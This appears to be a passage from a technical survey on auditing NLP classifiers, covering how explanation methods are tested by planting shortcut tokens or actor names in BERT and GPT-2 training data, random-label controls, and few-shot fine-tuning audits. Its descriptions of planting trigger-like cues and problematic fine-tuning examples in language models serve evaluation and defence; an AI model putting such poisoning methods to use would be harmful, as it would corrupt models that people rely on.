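Gradients performed very poorly in an earlier test. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) altered 30% of the SST-2 training examples, adding "dragon" to positive sentences and "lizard" to negative ones. For a BERT classifier, gradients ranked the planted word first in 12.1% of cases and integrated gradients in 13.5%.

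Bastings and colleagues blame the settings that Pezeshkpour and colleagues used, which reduced each token's gradient to a single score by averaging its numbers. They chose the average because it keeps the sign, but large positive and negative numbers cancel out. A token with the gradient (3, −3) has an average of 0 and an L2 norm of about 4.2, while a token with (0.5, 0.5) has an average of 0.5 and a norm of about 0.7. Averaging therefore ranks the second token above the first, even though the first is more influential.

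This probably explains most of the gap, but not all of it. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradients themselves, they still got a precision of 0.41 for single tokens in SST-2, over three times 12.1%. The design of the planted data may explain some of the difference. "Dragon" appeared only in sentences that really were positive, so the model could also predict the label from words like "great" or "moving". An explanation that ranked "great" above "dragon" might then have been correct. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the label regardless of the text.

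Pezeshkpour and colleagues got a better result with a method that combines word scores and training examples. For each test sentence, it uses BERT's internal representations to find the most similar 10% and the least similar 10% of the training examples. It then fits a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words, and reports the words with the highest weights. The top word was "dragon" or "lizard" in 99.0% of cases. However, the method is less directly tied to the model, because it identifies words that the similar examples share rather than words that changed the prediction.

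The same study also tested the approach on a shortcut that nobody had planted, the ratings written in IMDB reviews. Gradients placed a number from 1 to 10 among the top five tokens for 64% of reviews, compared with 78% for integrated gradients and 99% for the combined method. For HANS pairs that the model wrongly labelled as entailment, a close variant of the combined method picked out a word shared by both sentences of a training example 80.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for a random choice. So the approach can reveal some of the word-overlap pattern that scores on the test pair itself cannot.

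A method also has to help the person who reads its output. The researchers planted adjectives, first names or pronouns in IMDB reviews and asked nine graduate students to identify them from ten misclassified reviews. The students succeeded 3.7% of the time with influential training examples alone, 31.6% with integrated gradients and 47.0% with highlighted words in influential training examples. More than half the attempts failed even with the best explanations, though the researchers acknowledge that the set-up somewhat favoured their own method. The group was also small.

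### Real names and larger models

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used actors' names instead of invented tokens as the planted shortcut. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a decoder model (one that reads from left to right and predicts the next token), on short extracts from IMDB reviews. One actor appeared only in positive reviews and another only in negative ones. When the names occurred in 0.3% of the training data, or about 72 reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "negative" actor's name. When they occurred in 1%, the model misclassified every review containing the name associated with the opposite label.

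The model also learned the shortcut when the names didn't always match the label. When the names appeared in 0.1% of the data and matched the label 80% of the time, accuracy on reviews with a misleading name still dropped by 4 percentage points. Most real spurious correlations have exceptions too, so planted names are a more realistic test than tokens that always determine the label.

To test the explanations, Eshuijs and colleagues inserted either the "negative" actor's name or a random name into 1,000 positive reviews. A good method should give the "negative" actor's name the higher score. They measured this with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen instance of the actor's name scores higher than a randomly chosen instance of a random name. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect separation yields 1. LIME separated the names better than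 integrated gradients did at every frequency tested.

A new method, head-based token attribution, did about as well as LIME on AUROC and left a wider gap between the two sets of scores. It first selects the attention heads whose output pushes the model strongly towards one label. It then scores each token by multiplying each selected head's attention weight on that token by the label information the head would take from it, and adding up the results across heads. This takes one forward pass, compared with 3,000 for LIME. Misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 30 points, but by only 6 when the selected heads were switched off, which is good evidence that these heads were responsible for much of the shortcut.

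The researchers designed the method after studying this shortcut in the same model, so its success may not carry over to other shortcuts or models. The method may also mislead when a model uses a sentence's meaning instead of a shortcut, because a decoder can gather the meaning of the whole sentence at the final full stop, which would then get a high score. The comparison didn't include the gradient norm, the best method for BERT, so it doesn't show whether that method works on GPT-2.

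Most tests on larger decoder models have put the known cue in the prompt, without training the model to depend on it. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) used prompts with distracting material on models including Qwen2.5-3B and GPT-J-6B, which has six billion parameters. Gradient- and attention-based methods got negative scores for how well they matched the relevant tokens, while the paper's own method scored highest. *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (2025) added "You are a woman." or "You are a man." to 240 neutral instructions for three models, including GPT-4o mini.

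*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) planted problematic examples in the fine-tuning data of Llama-2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. But it tested whether attribution methods could find those training examples, not whether token scores could find a cue in the input. The results of such attribution methods also depend on their settings. In one case Yu and colleagues describe, changing only the loss function moved the correct training document to first place. An auditor who wants to use token scores on a large decoder would therefore be wise to run a planted test on that model rather than rely on the ranking for BERT.

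### Explaining a model with nothing to find

A planted shortcut gives the method a strong signal to detect. In *Explanation Bias is a Product*, Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) examined what explanation methods highlight when there is no signal. They generated sequences of 20 tokens, such as random strings of full stops and commas, and gave them random labels. They fine-tuned BERT and ModernBERT, a more recent model of the same type, ten times each with different random seeds. As expected, the models performed at chance on new sequences.

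For each of 1,000 test sequences, Kamp and colleagues recorded which token each of six explanation methods ranked first. The methods included LIME, plain gradients, integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. When there is nothing to learn, the top-ranked tokens should be spread evenly over the 20 positions. They measured how far the tokens were from an even spread on a scale from 0 to 1.

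Plain gradients showed the strongest preference for particular positions in five of the six combinations of model and dataset. The distance was between 0.39 and 0.53 for BERT, and reached 0.66 for ModernBERT on full stops and commas because the method very often selected the start of the sequence. Integrated gradients scored only 0.16 there but favoured full stops over commas. On average, the newer ModernBERT had less position bias than BERT but more bias towards particular tokens.

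Some of this bias may come from the models themselves. Even a model that has learned nothing useful computes its output from the input, and it may happen to react more to the first token than to the tenth. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that their measure mixes the model's bias with the method's. But the six methods gave different patterns for the same models, which is hard to explain if the models are the only source of the bias.

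The result seems to conflict with the gradient norm's excellent scores on BERT. A likely explanation is that a strong shortcut outweighs the methods' preferences for particular positions, while a weak one may not. In a second experiment, Kamp and colleagues trained the models to detect statements about causes, and the models did so almost perfectly. The position preferences were mostly mild there, but the figures are not directly comparable because the researchers counted three sentence positions instead of 20 token positions.

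As a control, auditors can train a copy of the model on shuffled labels, explain its predictions and note which tokens and positions rank highest. If the same full stop or first word also ranks highest in the real model's explanations, it should count for less as evidence. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can't replace this control, because both were close to zero for all six methods in the random-label experiment and so didn't identify the most biased method.

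### Scores for internal features

Planted signals can also test explanations of a model's internal parts. A common tool for producing these explanations is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent a model's internal state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Its encoder turns the state into feature activations, and its decoder rebuilds the state from them. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, but researchers hope each feature will stand for something a person can recognise.

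Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, trained a simple classifier to predict the sentiment of SST-2 sentences from the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder on the eighth layer of GPT-2 Small. They used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the classifier's predictions. They then built 100 pairs of sentences with a known difference. In some pairs they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, and in others they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence. SHAP should rank a feature highly if its activation changed between the two sentences.

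SHAP achieved an AUROC of 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing. Yet the deletions did affect GPT-2's output. The likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word moved in the expected direction in 77% of those pairs. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to stand out. An audit that uses SHAP scores on such features may therefore detect a cue that is present but miss the effect of one that is absent.

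Explaining each sentence separately scored 0.792 on the insertion test, the same as a fixed ranking of features averaged over 2,000 other sentences. The inserted clauses all had the same form, which may have made the task easier.

The study also changed feature activations directly and measured the effect on GPT-2's preference between the two words. Across 116 features, the sizes of the SHAP scores and of these effects had a rank correlation of only 0.26 to 0.28, and the scores did not reliably predict the direction of the effects. The mismatch may arise partly because SHAP explained the added classifier while the intervention tested GPT-2, and the two may rely on different features. SHAP, integrated gradients and a gradient-times-input method agreed with one another much more closely than SHAP's scores matched the measured effects, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Auditors therefore shouldn't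 take agreement between methods as proof that they are right.

### What a pass allows

If a method finds the planted shortcut, the auditor can reasonably use it, with the same settings, to look for shortcuts of that type in models of the same family. The results for BERT and the LSTM don't support using it more broadly. The auditor is still assuming that the method works on the real model as it did on the planted copy, which is more plausible when the two share pre-trained weights, training procedure and kind of text.

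The planted shortcut should resemble the one the auditor suspects. An auditor worried about names should plant real names in a small share of the examples, allow some exceptions to the pattern, and repeat the training with several random seeds. Before judging any explanation, they should confirm that the model relies on the names. If a method misses a shortcut known to control the predictions, it is unlikely to find a weaker one.

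Even if an explanation method passes this test, a model whose explanations look harmless may still rely on a shortcut. A method that reliably finds names may miss a rule based on word order or on overlap between two sentences. To check for an overlap rule, the auditor would have to plant an overlap shortcut and test a method that can show overlap.

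## Comparing explanations with the training data in few-shot fine-tuning

Once an explanation method has passed a planted test, the auditor can apply it to the adapted model. Each explanation covers a single prediction, so the auditor has to combine many to see what the model generally relies on, then compare the result with the training data. Chen and colleagues designed an audit of this kind in 2022 for few-shot fine-tuning, which updates a model's weights on very few labelled examples. They concluded that models can improve quickly by picking up stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") and shallow patterns in the data. The design is still a good template, but several of the results have other possible explanations.

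### Two models, three tasks and very little data

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. They trained each model on one dataset, then evaluated it on a test set from that dataset and another from a different source.

| Task | Training and in-domain test | Out-of-domain test |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | IMDB film reviews | Yelp reviews |
| Natural language inference | SNLI | MNLI |
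| Paraphrase identification | QQP, pairs of questions from the website Quora | TwitterPPDB, pairs of texts from Twitter |

The experiments used between 0 and 1% of the training data and averaged the accuracy over five runs. The same percentage can mean very different amounts of data. For example, 0.05% is 9 reviews from IMDB, but about 275 pairs from SNLI and 180 from QQP.

They computed sampled Shapley values, which had scored best in their deletion test, for 1,000 test examples per dataset. They kept the top ten tokens of each review and the top six of each sentence pair, then grouped these tokens by the model's predicted label.

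### Prediction bias

Before fine-tuning, the models gave nearly all inputs the same label on several datasets. Chen and colleagues measured this with a score they call prediction bias:

bias = |(T₁ − T₂)/(T₁ + T₂) − (D₁ − D₂)/(D₁ + D₂)|

The model assigns its most frequent label to T₁ test examples and its least frequent label to T₂. Those labels are correct for D₁ and D₂ test examples, respectively. The score is 0 if the predictions match the true balance between the two labels, and it can't exceed 2.

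RoBERTa called all 20,215 QQP test pairs paraphrases before fine-tuning, although only 7,447 of them are:

bias = |(20,215 − 0)/20,215 − (7,447 − 12,768)/20,215| = |1 + 0.26| = 1.26

The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent, with the bias in brackets.

| Share of training data | IMDB | SNLI | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49.73 (0.97) | 35.30 (0.65) | 45.10 (0.46) |
| 0.05% | 60.31 (0.41) | 63.20 (0.08) | 69.82 (0.16) |
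| 0.5% | 84.71 (0.05) | 77.63 (0.06) | 79.06 (0.02) |
| 1% | 85.46 (0.05) | 80.33 (0.06) | 80.16 (0.05) |

Fine-tuning on nine film reviews raised BERT's accuracy by more than ten percentage points and cut its bias by more than half. The out-of-domain results varied. With 0.5% of the data, BERT did better on Yelp (88.19%) than on IMDB, but scored only 55.37% on MNLI, where its bias was still 0.45.

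A model's bias score can fall even if the model hasn't learned to tell the labels apart. After RoBERTa had trained on 0.01% of QQP, or about 36 pairs, its bias on TwitterPPDB dropped from 1.62 to 0.38 and its accuracy rose from 18.93% to 81.07%. A model that called every pair a paraphrase would get exactly the first bias and accuracy, and one that called every pair a non-paraphrase would get exactly the second. So RoBERTa seems to have switched from always predicting "paraphrase" to always predicting "non-paraphrase", which happened to be right more often. Auditors can check for this by counting the model's predictions for each label.

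### Which tokens go with which label

To connect tokens with labels, Chen and colleagues used local mutual information (LMI), a score for how strongly a token goes with a label, weighted by how often the two occur together. Let E be the collection of top tokens from all the explanations, with repeats. For a token e and a predicted label y,

LMI(e, y) = p(e, y) · log[p(y | e) / p(y)]

Here p(e, y) is the share of E that consists of token e under label y, p(y | e) is the share of e's occurrences that fall under y, and p(y) is the share of E that falls under y. The logarithm is positive when e is more concentrated under y than the average token is. Multiplying by p(e, y) gives more weight to frequent tokens.

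The table shows the ten highest-scoring tokens for BERT. "Start" and "separator" stand for the special tokens that mark the beginning of the input and the end of each text. A hyphen marks a piece of a longer word.

| Dataset and label | No fine-tuning | 0.5% of the training data |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, negative | we, -zog, quotation mark, -men, opening bracket, apostrophe, separator, capitalism, lynch, hell | bad, not, no, worst, t, off, terrible, nothing, stupid, boring |
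| IMDB, positive | full stop, start, separator, s, comma, t, movie, film, plot, closing bracket | separator, and, great, full stop, good, start, love, comma, film, characters |
| SNLI, entailment | a, separator, man, the, woman, dog, sitting, sits, his, fire | separator, full stop, start, and, is, a, man, there, woman, people |
| SNLI, contradiction | separator, start, is, the, a, comma, are, in, of, there | the, a, in, separator, at, sitting, with, man, on, playing |
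| SNLI, neutral | full stop, people, woman, girl, are, playing, looking, start, group, boy | separator, are, for, full stop, man, start, is, the, a, girl |

After the model had trained on nine IMDB reviews, the top tokens for "negative" were frequent words unrelated to sentiment. Chen and colleagues infer that the gain in accuracy had no reasonable basis. Words such as "bad" and "great" appeared after the model had trained on about 100 reviews, or 0.5% of the data. On SNLI, function words still filled most of the top-token lists at 0.5% of the data, or about 2,700 pairs, even though BERT classified 77.63% of the test pairs correctly.

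The paraphrase lists may reflect a shortcut that the paper doesn't discuss. At 0.5%, the top tokens for "paraphrase" on QQP included "trump", "india", "sex" and the two pieces of "Quora". On TwitterPPDB they included "trump", "obama", "inauguration" and "repeal", although "trump" had headed the list for "non-paraphrase" before fine-tuning. BERT may have learned that questions on certain topics are often duplicates. But an unusual word in both texts is also fair evidence that they mean the same thing, so the lists can't show whether BERT relied on the shortcut.

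### Measuring the distance between two token lists

Chen and colleagues also wanted to measure how far the explanations moved during fine-tuning and how closely they matched the training examples. They set the LMI of every token outside the explanations to 0 and divided each remaining score by the total, so that the scores for a label add up to 1. They then compared pairs of these distributions by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

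KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · log[P(w)/Q(w)], summed over all tokens w

The result is 0 if the two distributions are the same and grows as Q gives less weight to tokens that are important in P. For example, if P gives "great" and "film" 0.5 each while Q gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.1) = 0.51.

For P, Chen and colleagues used either the model's explanations before fine-tuning or the word statistics of the few-shot training examples. The table gives some of the values for BERT.

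| P and share of training data | IMDB negative | IMDB positive | SNLI entailment | SNLI contradiction | SNLI neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before fine-tuning, 0.05% | 2.26 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Model before fine-tuning, 1% | 1.21 | 1.60 | 0.80 | 1.02 | 0.65 |
| Training examples, 0.05% | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Training examples, 1% | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

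They conclude that labels adapt at different rates, because at first the explanations change most for the labels that the model had rarely predicted before fine-tuning ("negative" on IMDB). They also suggest that models pick up shallow patterns more easily in sentence-pair tasks, because the explanations on SNLI and QQP are closer to the training data overall than those on IMDB.

These distances are safer to use as a rough ranking than as precise measurements, because the paper doesn't explain how it handles two cases. First, LMI is negative for a token that occurs under a label less often than average, but a probability distribution can't contain negative values. Second, the divergence is infinite if Q is 0 for a token that has weight in P.

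The difference between IMDB and SNLI may also come from how the study selects tokens. Ten tokens are about 4% of an average IMDB review, while six are perhaps a fifth of a short SNLI pair. Explanations that contain a fifth of the text will resemble its overall word statistics, whatever the model relies on. The SNLI statistics are also computed from far more training examples. A useful control would be to pick the same number of tokens at random from each test text and measure their distance from the training data.

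Explanations for Yelp reviews were mostly closer to the IMDB training data than explanations for IMDB reviews. Chen and colleagues suggest that models may apply shallow patterns from the in-domain data to the new dataset. Yet BERT and RoBERTa were both more accurate on Yelp than on IMDB once they trained on 0.5% of the data. Any patterns they carried over worked well on Yelp, perhaps because "great" and "bad" mean much the same in both kinds of review.

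### What an untrained head can show

The claim that pre-trained models are biased towards one label depends on what the model was at 0% of the training data. Chen and colleagues used a classification head, which normally starts from random weights, but they don't state how they initialized theirs. In *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, Zhang and Pavlick (2025) state that their model with no training examples is the pre-trained model with a random head. The 0% models in the 2022 audit almost certainly had random heads too.

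In that case, the bias reveals little about pre-training. A random head turns the model's internal state into label scores using arbitrary weights. If different texts produce broadly similar states, the model will predict the same label almost every time, and the random weights will determine which one. RoBERTa's results fit this account. Its accuracy at 0% matches the share of one label in each test set to two decimal places, for instance 50.17% on IMDB and 33.55% on SNLI. These figures are supposed to be averages over five runs, but five random heads would be very unlikely to all favor the same label on every task. The 0% results probably come from just one head per task.

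The distances from the original model have the same weakness, because they measure how far the explanations moved from a partly arbitrary starting point. But the untrained model is a useful control. When the head has learned nothing, this combination of Shapley values and LMI puts punctuation, special tokens and "film" in the list for "positive". Full stops, commas, special tokens and "film" are still in that list at 0.5%, so their presence is poor evidence that the fine-tuned model relies on them.

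Having the model fill in a blank avoids the problem of the random head. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, did this with BERT on HANS, a challenge set in which the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis. Without fine-tuning, BERT scored 57.5% on the pairs where "entailment" is correct and 53.1% on the others. After prompt-based fine-tuning on 32 MNLI examples per label, those scores were 98.3% and 3.3%. Rajaee and colleagues conclude that the overlap bias comes from fine-tuning, not pre-training. The result counts against a strong initial preference for either label on such pairs. But BERT's accuracy on MNLI was only 42.0% before fine-tuning, so it could hardly do the task and may not have followed any consistent rule.

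### Rare words before fine-tuning, frequent words after

The odd words in BERT's first "negative" list appear there because BERT rarely predicted "negative" before fine-tuning. Its bias of 0.97 means that it classified only about 14 of every 1,000 IMDB reviews as negative. If the explained reviews were typical, about 140 of the 10,000 top tokens came from negative predictions, and p(negative) was 0.014. A word highlighted once, in one of those 14 reviews, has an LMI of 0.0001 · log(1/0.014) = 0.00043. A word like "film" would get the same score, 0.0012 · log(0.02/0.014) = 0.00043, if it were highlighted 600 times, 12 of them in negative predictions. A single review about capitalism could therefore put "capitalism" near the top.

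Chen and colleagues suggest that these rarer tokens may have appeared in the model's pre-training data, but the small sample is enough to account for them. The small sample would also help explain why the "negative" explanations seemed to change so much after nine reviews (2.26, against 0.45 for "positive"), because a list based on 14 reviews will differ from almost any list based on hundreds. To reduce this problem, an auditor can explain equal numbers of predictions for each label, or set a minimum number of occurrences for a token. *TAME* (2026), which scores the response tokens used to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, controls for rarity by comparing tokens only with others to which the base model assigned similar probabilities.

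When the predictions are more balanced, LMI favours common words instead. Suppose the explanations contain 1,000 tokens, half of them from negative predictions. "The" occurs 200 times, 120 of them from negative predictions, and "bad" occurs 40 times, 36 of them from negative predictions.

- LMI("the", negative) = 0.120 · log(0.60/0.50) = 0.0219
- LMI("bad", negative) = 0.036 · log(0.90/0.50) = 0.0212

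"The" ranks higher than "bad", although "the" is only slightly more common in reviews labeled "negative", while 90% of the uses of "bad" are in those reviews. An auditor who saw only the ranking might conclude that the model relies on articles such as "the" to classify reviews.

LMI favours frequent words by design. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) chose it in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* because ranking by p(y | e) alone favours rare phrases, since a phrase that occurs once gets a perfect score. They used LMI to find phrases that predict the label in FEVER, a collection of claims that evidence supports or refutes. Their top phrases for "refutes" are mostly real clues, such as "did not" and "failed to". But "to be" also ranks above "unable to", although only 50% of its uses are in refuted claims, compared with 88% for "unable to". In *AmbiFC* (2021), another fact-checking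 dataset, some word pairs have a high LMI simply because they are frequent. A classifier that saw only the claims reached 62.2% accuracy, against 60.5% for always choosing the most common label, so the claims held few usable clues.

The published token lists also conflict with the LMI formula. A token that is more common than average under one label must be less common than average under another, so no token can have a positive LMI for every label. Yet "a", "man" and the separator are among the top ten for all three SNLI labels at 0.5%. The calculation must have differed from the formula in some detail, such as how it counted labels or combined the five runs. For instance, if it estimated p(y) by counting texts instead of tokens, the ratio inside the logarithm would be too large and frequency would matter even more.

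So a function word near the top of such a list is weak evidence of a fault, while a rarer word is more informative. "Boring" and "stupid" reached the top ten for "negative" even though LMI tends to rank common words higher, which is good evidence that BERT linked them with that label. It is less clear what BERT used after nine reviews. IMDB is balanced, so spreading the predictions more evenly wouldn't raise accuracy by itself, and the extra ten points must come from something in the reviews that correlates with the true label. It could be weak signals in function words, or many sentiment words that were each too rare to top the list. Reporting p(y | e) and the number of occurrences next to each LMI score would help distinguish these possibilities.

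### Comparing explanations with a full training set

Chen and colleagues built partly on *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models* (Du, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2021), which compared explanations with the whole training set. Du and colleagues ranked every word in the MNLI training data by its LMI with each label and called the top 5% the head of the distribution. The head consists largely of stop words, punctuation, numbers and negations. Du and colleagues then used integrated gradients to explain BERT's predictions on the training examples and checked whether the highest-scoring words were in the head.

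| Where Du and colleagues looked | MNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|
| The top word | 25.3% | 10.8% |
| Either of the top two | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Any of the top three | 66.0% | 31.4% |

Du and colleagues take these figures as evidence that models rely too much on the head, but they don't report how often a randomly chosen word would fall in the head. Comparing the figures with 5% would be misleading, because a small number of very common words makes up much of any English text, and LMI favours those words. If the head covers a quarter of the running text, a top-word rate of 25.3% is about what chance would produce.

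Another of their results is harder to explain by word frequency. The top word came from the hypothesis in 75.8% of entailment examples, 94.6% of contradictions and 96.3% of neutral pairs. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, often with stock phrases, so a model that used those phrases would produce this pattern. However, Du and colleagues computed the gradients from the output of BERT's encoder rather than from the original word embeddings. By that stage, a hypothesis word's position already holds information from the premise, so a high score there doesn't show that BERT ignored the premise.

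The best support for their approach comes from retraining. They gave each training example a shortcut score and trained a new model to be less confident on examples with high scores. One version scored an example only by whether either of its two top words was in the head. It raised accuracy on a harder subset of MNLI from 75.38% to 76.56%, whereas randomly reassigned scores lowered it to 73.66%. So matching explanations with the training data did pick out something useful. On HANS, accuracy rose from 52.17% to 57.12% with this version and to 55.28% with random scores, so much of that gain didn't depend on finding the right examples.

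The lists also contain words that a model should use. Du and colleagues give an example in which the premise is about raising national saving to 19 and the hypothesis states that savings are 18 now. BERT wrongly answered "entailment", and they describe the highlighted "18" as a shortcut. But the pair is a contradiction because 18 differs from 19, so a good model should give "18" a high score too. The same applies to "not", which appears on standard lists of stop words. An auditor who counts every such word as irrelevant to the task will overestimate the number of faults.

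### Word overlap leaves no trace in a token list

On SNLI, the distance between BERT's explanations for "entailment" and the training data fell from 0.70 with 0.01% of the data to 0.14 with 1%. The other two labels showed no such fall. Chen and colleagues take this to confirm that models use word overlap to predict entailment.

But token lists, like the word scores behind them, treat "man" the same whether or not it also occurs in the other sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava note the same limitation in a related statistic, which can't express features that span both sentences, such as the ratio of their lengths.

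BERT may instead have linked vague hypotheses with entailment, whether or not they repeat words from the premise. This explanation fits the entailment list better than the overlap rule does. The list includes "is", "there", "man", "woman" and "people", which suit vague statements like "People are outside". Such statements are easy to write when a crowdworker has to produce something that must be true. An auditor would have to edit the inputs to choose between the two explanations.

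The evidence that models learn the overlap rule from few examples comes from their behaviour. Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda (2022), in *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?*, trained RoBERTa-large to fill in a blank, using 16 MNLI examples per label. It scored 98.7% on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule works and 7.4% on those where it fails. When they trained it on SNLI instead, it scored 91.3% and 31.7%.

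Utama and colleagues found a similar decline outside HANS. On PAWS, a test with many non-paraphrases that share most of their words, RoBERTa-large's F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) fell from 51.8 before fine-tuning to 29.6 after fine-tuning on 512 QQP examples per label. With a classification head, the model scored slightly lower, at 26.8. The overall pattern held when they trained for more or fewer passes over the same examples, so they attribute the shortcut to the number of examples rather than the number of training steps.

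Some cues affect a model only when it is trained on more examples. Kavumba and colleagues also used COPA, in which a model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Some of the correct answers contain cues that let a model pick them without the question. With 8 training examples, RoBERTa-large was about equally accurate with and without such cues (79.1% and 77.4%). With 100, the gap widened, with accuracies of 84.6% and 80.0%. An audit of a model trained on few examples can therefore miss a shortcut that appears with more.

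The few-shot data is very unlikely to have taught the overlap rule through pairs like those in HANS, where the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. Zhang and Pavlick found such full overlap in only 1.6% of MNLI's entailment pairs and about 0.1% of the others. A sample of 16 entailment pairs therefore contains about 0.25 full-overlap pairs on average, and counterexamples are even rarer. Models probably extend the rule from pairs with partial overlap. If so, comparing explanations with the few-shot examples would miss the problem for a second reason, because those examples usually include no full-overlap pairs.

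Rajaee and colleagues show that the pattern isn't simply a preference for shared words either. They fine-tuned BERT on all of MNLI and sorted SNLI pairs by the fraction of hypothesis words that also occur in the premise.

| Overlap | Accuracy on entailment (%) | Accuracy on other pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 99.7 | 13.3 |
| At least 80% but not complete | 92.9 | 83.0 |
| 40 to 60% | 74.2 | 91.9 |
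| Under 20% but not zero | 55.5 | 96.7 |

The strong bias towards "entailment" appeared only when the overlap was complete. When there was little overlap, BERT was biased towards "non-entailment" and missed almost half of the true entailments. HANS contains only examples with complete overlap, so it can't detect this second bias, and three common methods for reducing the first bias did little to reduce the second.

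### Explanations at different training sizes

Words that people have highlighted as justifying a label can help to interpret explanations from few-shot models. Zhou, Adel and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Pre-Trained Language Models with Attribution Scores*, used two datasets with such highlights, one of tweets and the other based on SNLI. They trained BERT and RoBERTa models on from eight examples to the full training set, either using a classification head or having the model fill in a blank. They measured plausibility by how well the attribution scores matched the human highlights, and faithfulness by how quickly performance dropped as they masked the highest-scoring words.

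With the smallest training sets, explanations of the prompt-based models were significantly more plausible than those of models with a classification head. The trend reversed as the training set grew, but the differences between the two kinds of model weren't significant with the largest sets. Zhou and colleagues suggest that prompt-based models learn the task sooner. This supports the 2022 audit's broader finding that a model with a new head relies at first on words people wouldn't consider relevant.

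With sampled Shapley values, explanations of models with a head were more faithful than those of prompt-based models at every training size. The lower plausibility of the explanations for models with a head in the smallest training sets may well therefore be due to the models and not the explanation method.

The overlap results show why more plausible explanations don't make a prompt-based model safe. Kavumba and colleagues' prompt-based model, trained on very few examples, got more than nine in ten of the HANS pairs wrong where overlap misleads. People who label an entailment pair may well highlight the words the two sentences share, and a model that only checks for overlap could depend on the same words.

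### Larger and newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that models with seven or eight billion parameters still learn the overlap rule when they adapt to MNLI. Zhang and Pavlick fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with a classification head, then trained it further on synthetic pairs from another copy of the model. In one condition, they selected the pairs so that every entailment example had complete overlap and no other example did. Accuracy then fell towards zero on the HANS pairs where the overlap rule gives the wrong answer. Unselected synthetic data did not consistently have this effect. A strong enough pattern in the training data can therefore control the predictions of a model much larger than BERT.

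In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small subset of MNLI. The table shows their results alongside those of Rajaee and colleagues for smaller models. All figures are percentages.

| Model | MNLI training data | MNLI accuracy | HANS, overlap rule right | HANS, overlap rule wrong |
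|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, filling the blank | None | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| BERT-base, filling the blank | 32 per label | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| BERT-base, filling the blank | 512 per label | 61.4 | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| BERT-base, classification head | All | 84.2 | 98.5 | 29.3 |
| RoBERTa-base, classification head | All | 87.2 | 98.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Small subset | 92.0 | 99.9 | 39.2 |
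| Qwen 2.5 7B | Small subset | 92.8 | 99.2 | 45.1 |

The newer models are far better at MNLI, yet they still get more than half of the misleading HANS pairs wrong. Part of the cause is that several rules can fit a small training set equally well. The 2026 study demonstrates this with 200 arithmetic examples in which the answer is always both the first number plus two and the second number minus two, so the data doesn't show which rule the developers want. Adding a training signal based on a written description of the intended rule raised Llama's accuracy from 65.3 to 96.3% when that rule used the first number. The same technique helped less on the misleading HANS pairs, raising Llama's accuracy from 39.2 to 47.5%.

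These two studies measure behaviour without computing explanations, so they can't show whether token lists for the larger models would look like BERT's. In a small test of explanations, Zhou and colleagues gave Vicuna, a chat model based on LLaMA, eight examples in the prompt and explained its answers to 100 test inputs per dataset. Sampled Shapley values matched the human highlights best, scoring 0.59 on tweets and 0.55 on the SNLI-based data, where random scores would give about 0.44 and 0.48. Attention did no better than chance on the SNLI-based data (0.43). But Vicuna's weights didn't change, so the test concerns learning from a prompt, not fine-tuning. For fine-tuned models of this size, the overlap shortcut now has better support than the claim about stop words.

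## Following explanations from checkpoint to checkpoint

The 2022 few-shot audit compared separate models, each trained on a different amount of data. Its results suggest that explanations change as the data grows, but they can't show when a particular model changed. For that, an auditor has to explain the same inputs at each checkpoint of a single training run.

An explanation of the final model alone can't show where the model's behaviour came from. Suppose an explanation of a fine-tuned sentiment classifier gives "7/10" the highest importance score in a film review. The pre-trained model may already have treated written scores as praise. Or the classifier may have learned to do so during fine-tuning, either from a quirk in this training set or because any training on film reviews would have taught it that. The final explanation looks the same in every case. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues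 (2026), in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, call this "explanatory underdetermination". They argue that a better explanation method wouldn't help, because the missing information is in a different model.

### Measuring how far explanations move

A probe set is a fixed sample of held-out inputs that the auditor explains at every checkpoint, so a change in the explanations can't come from a change in the sample. The few-shot audit lacked this safeguard. It grouped explanations by predicted label before measuring the distance between word statistics, so the texts in each group changed whenever the predictions did.

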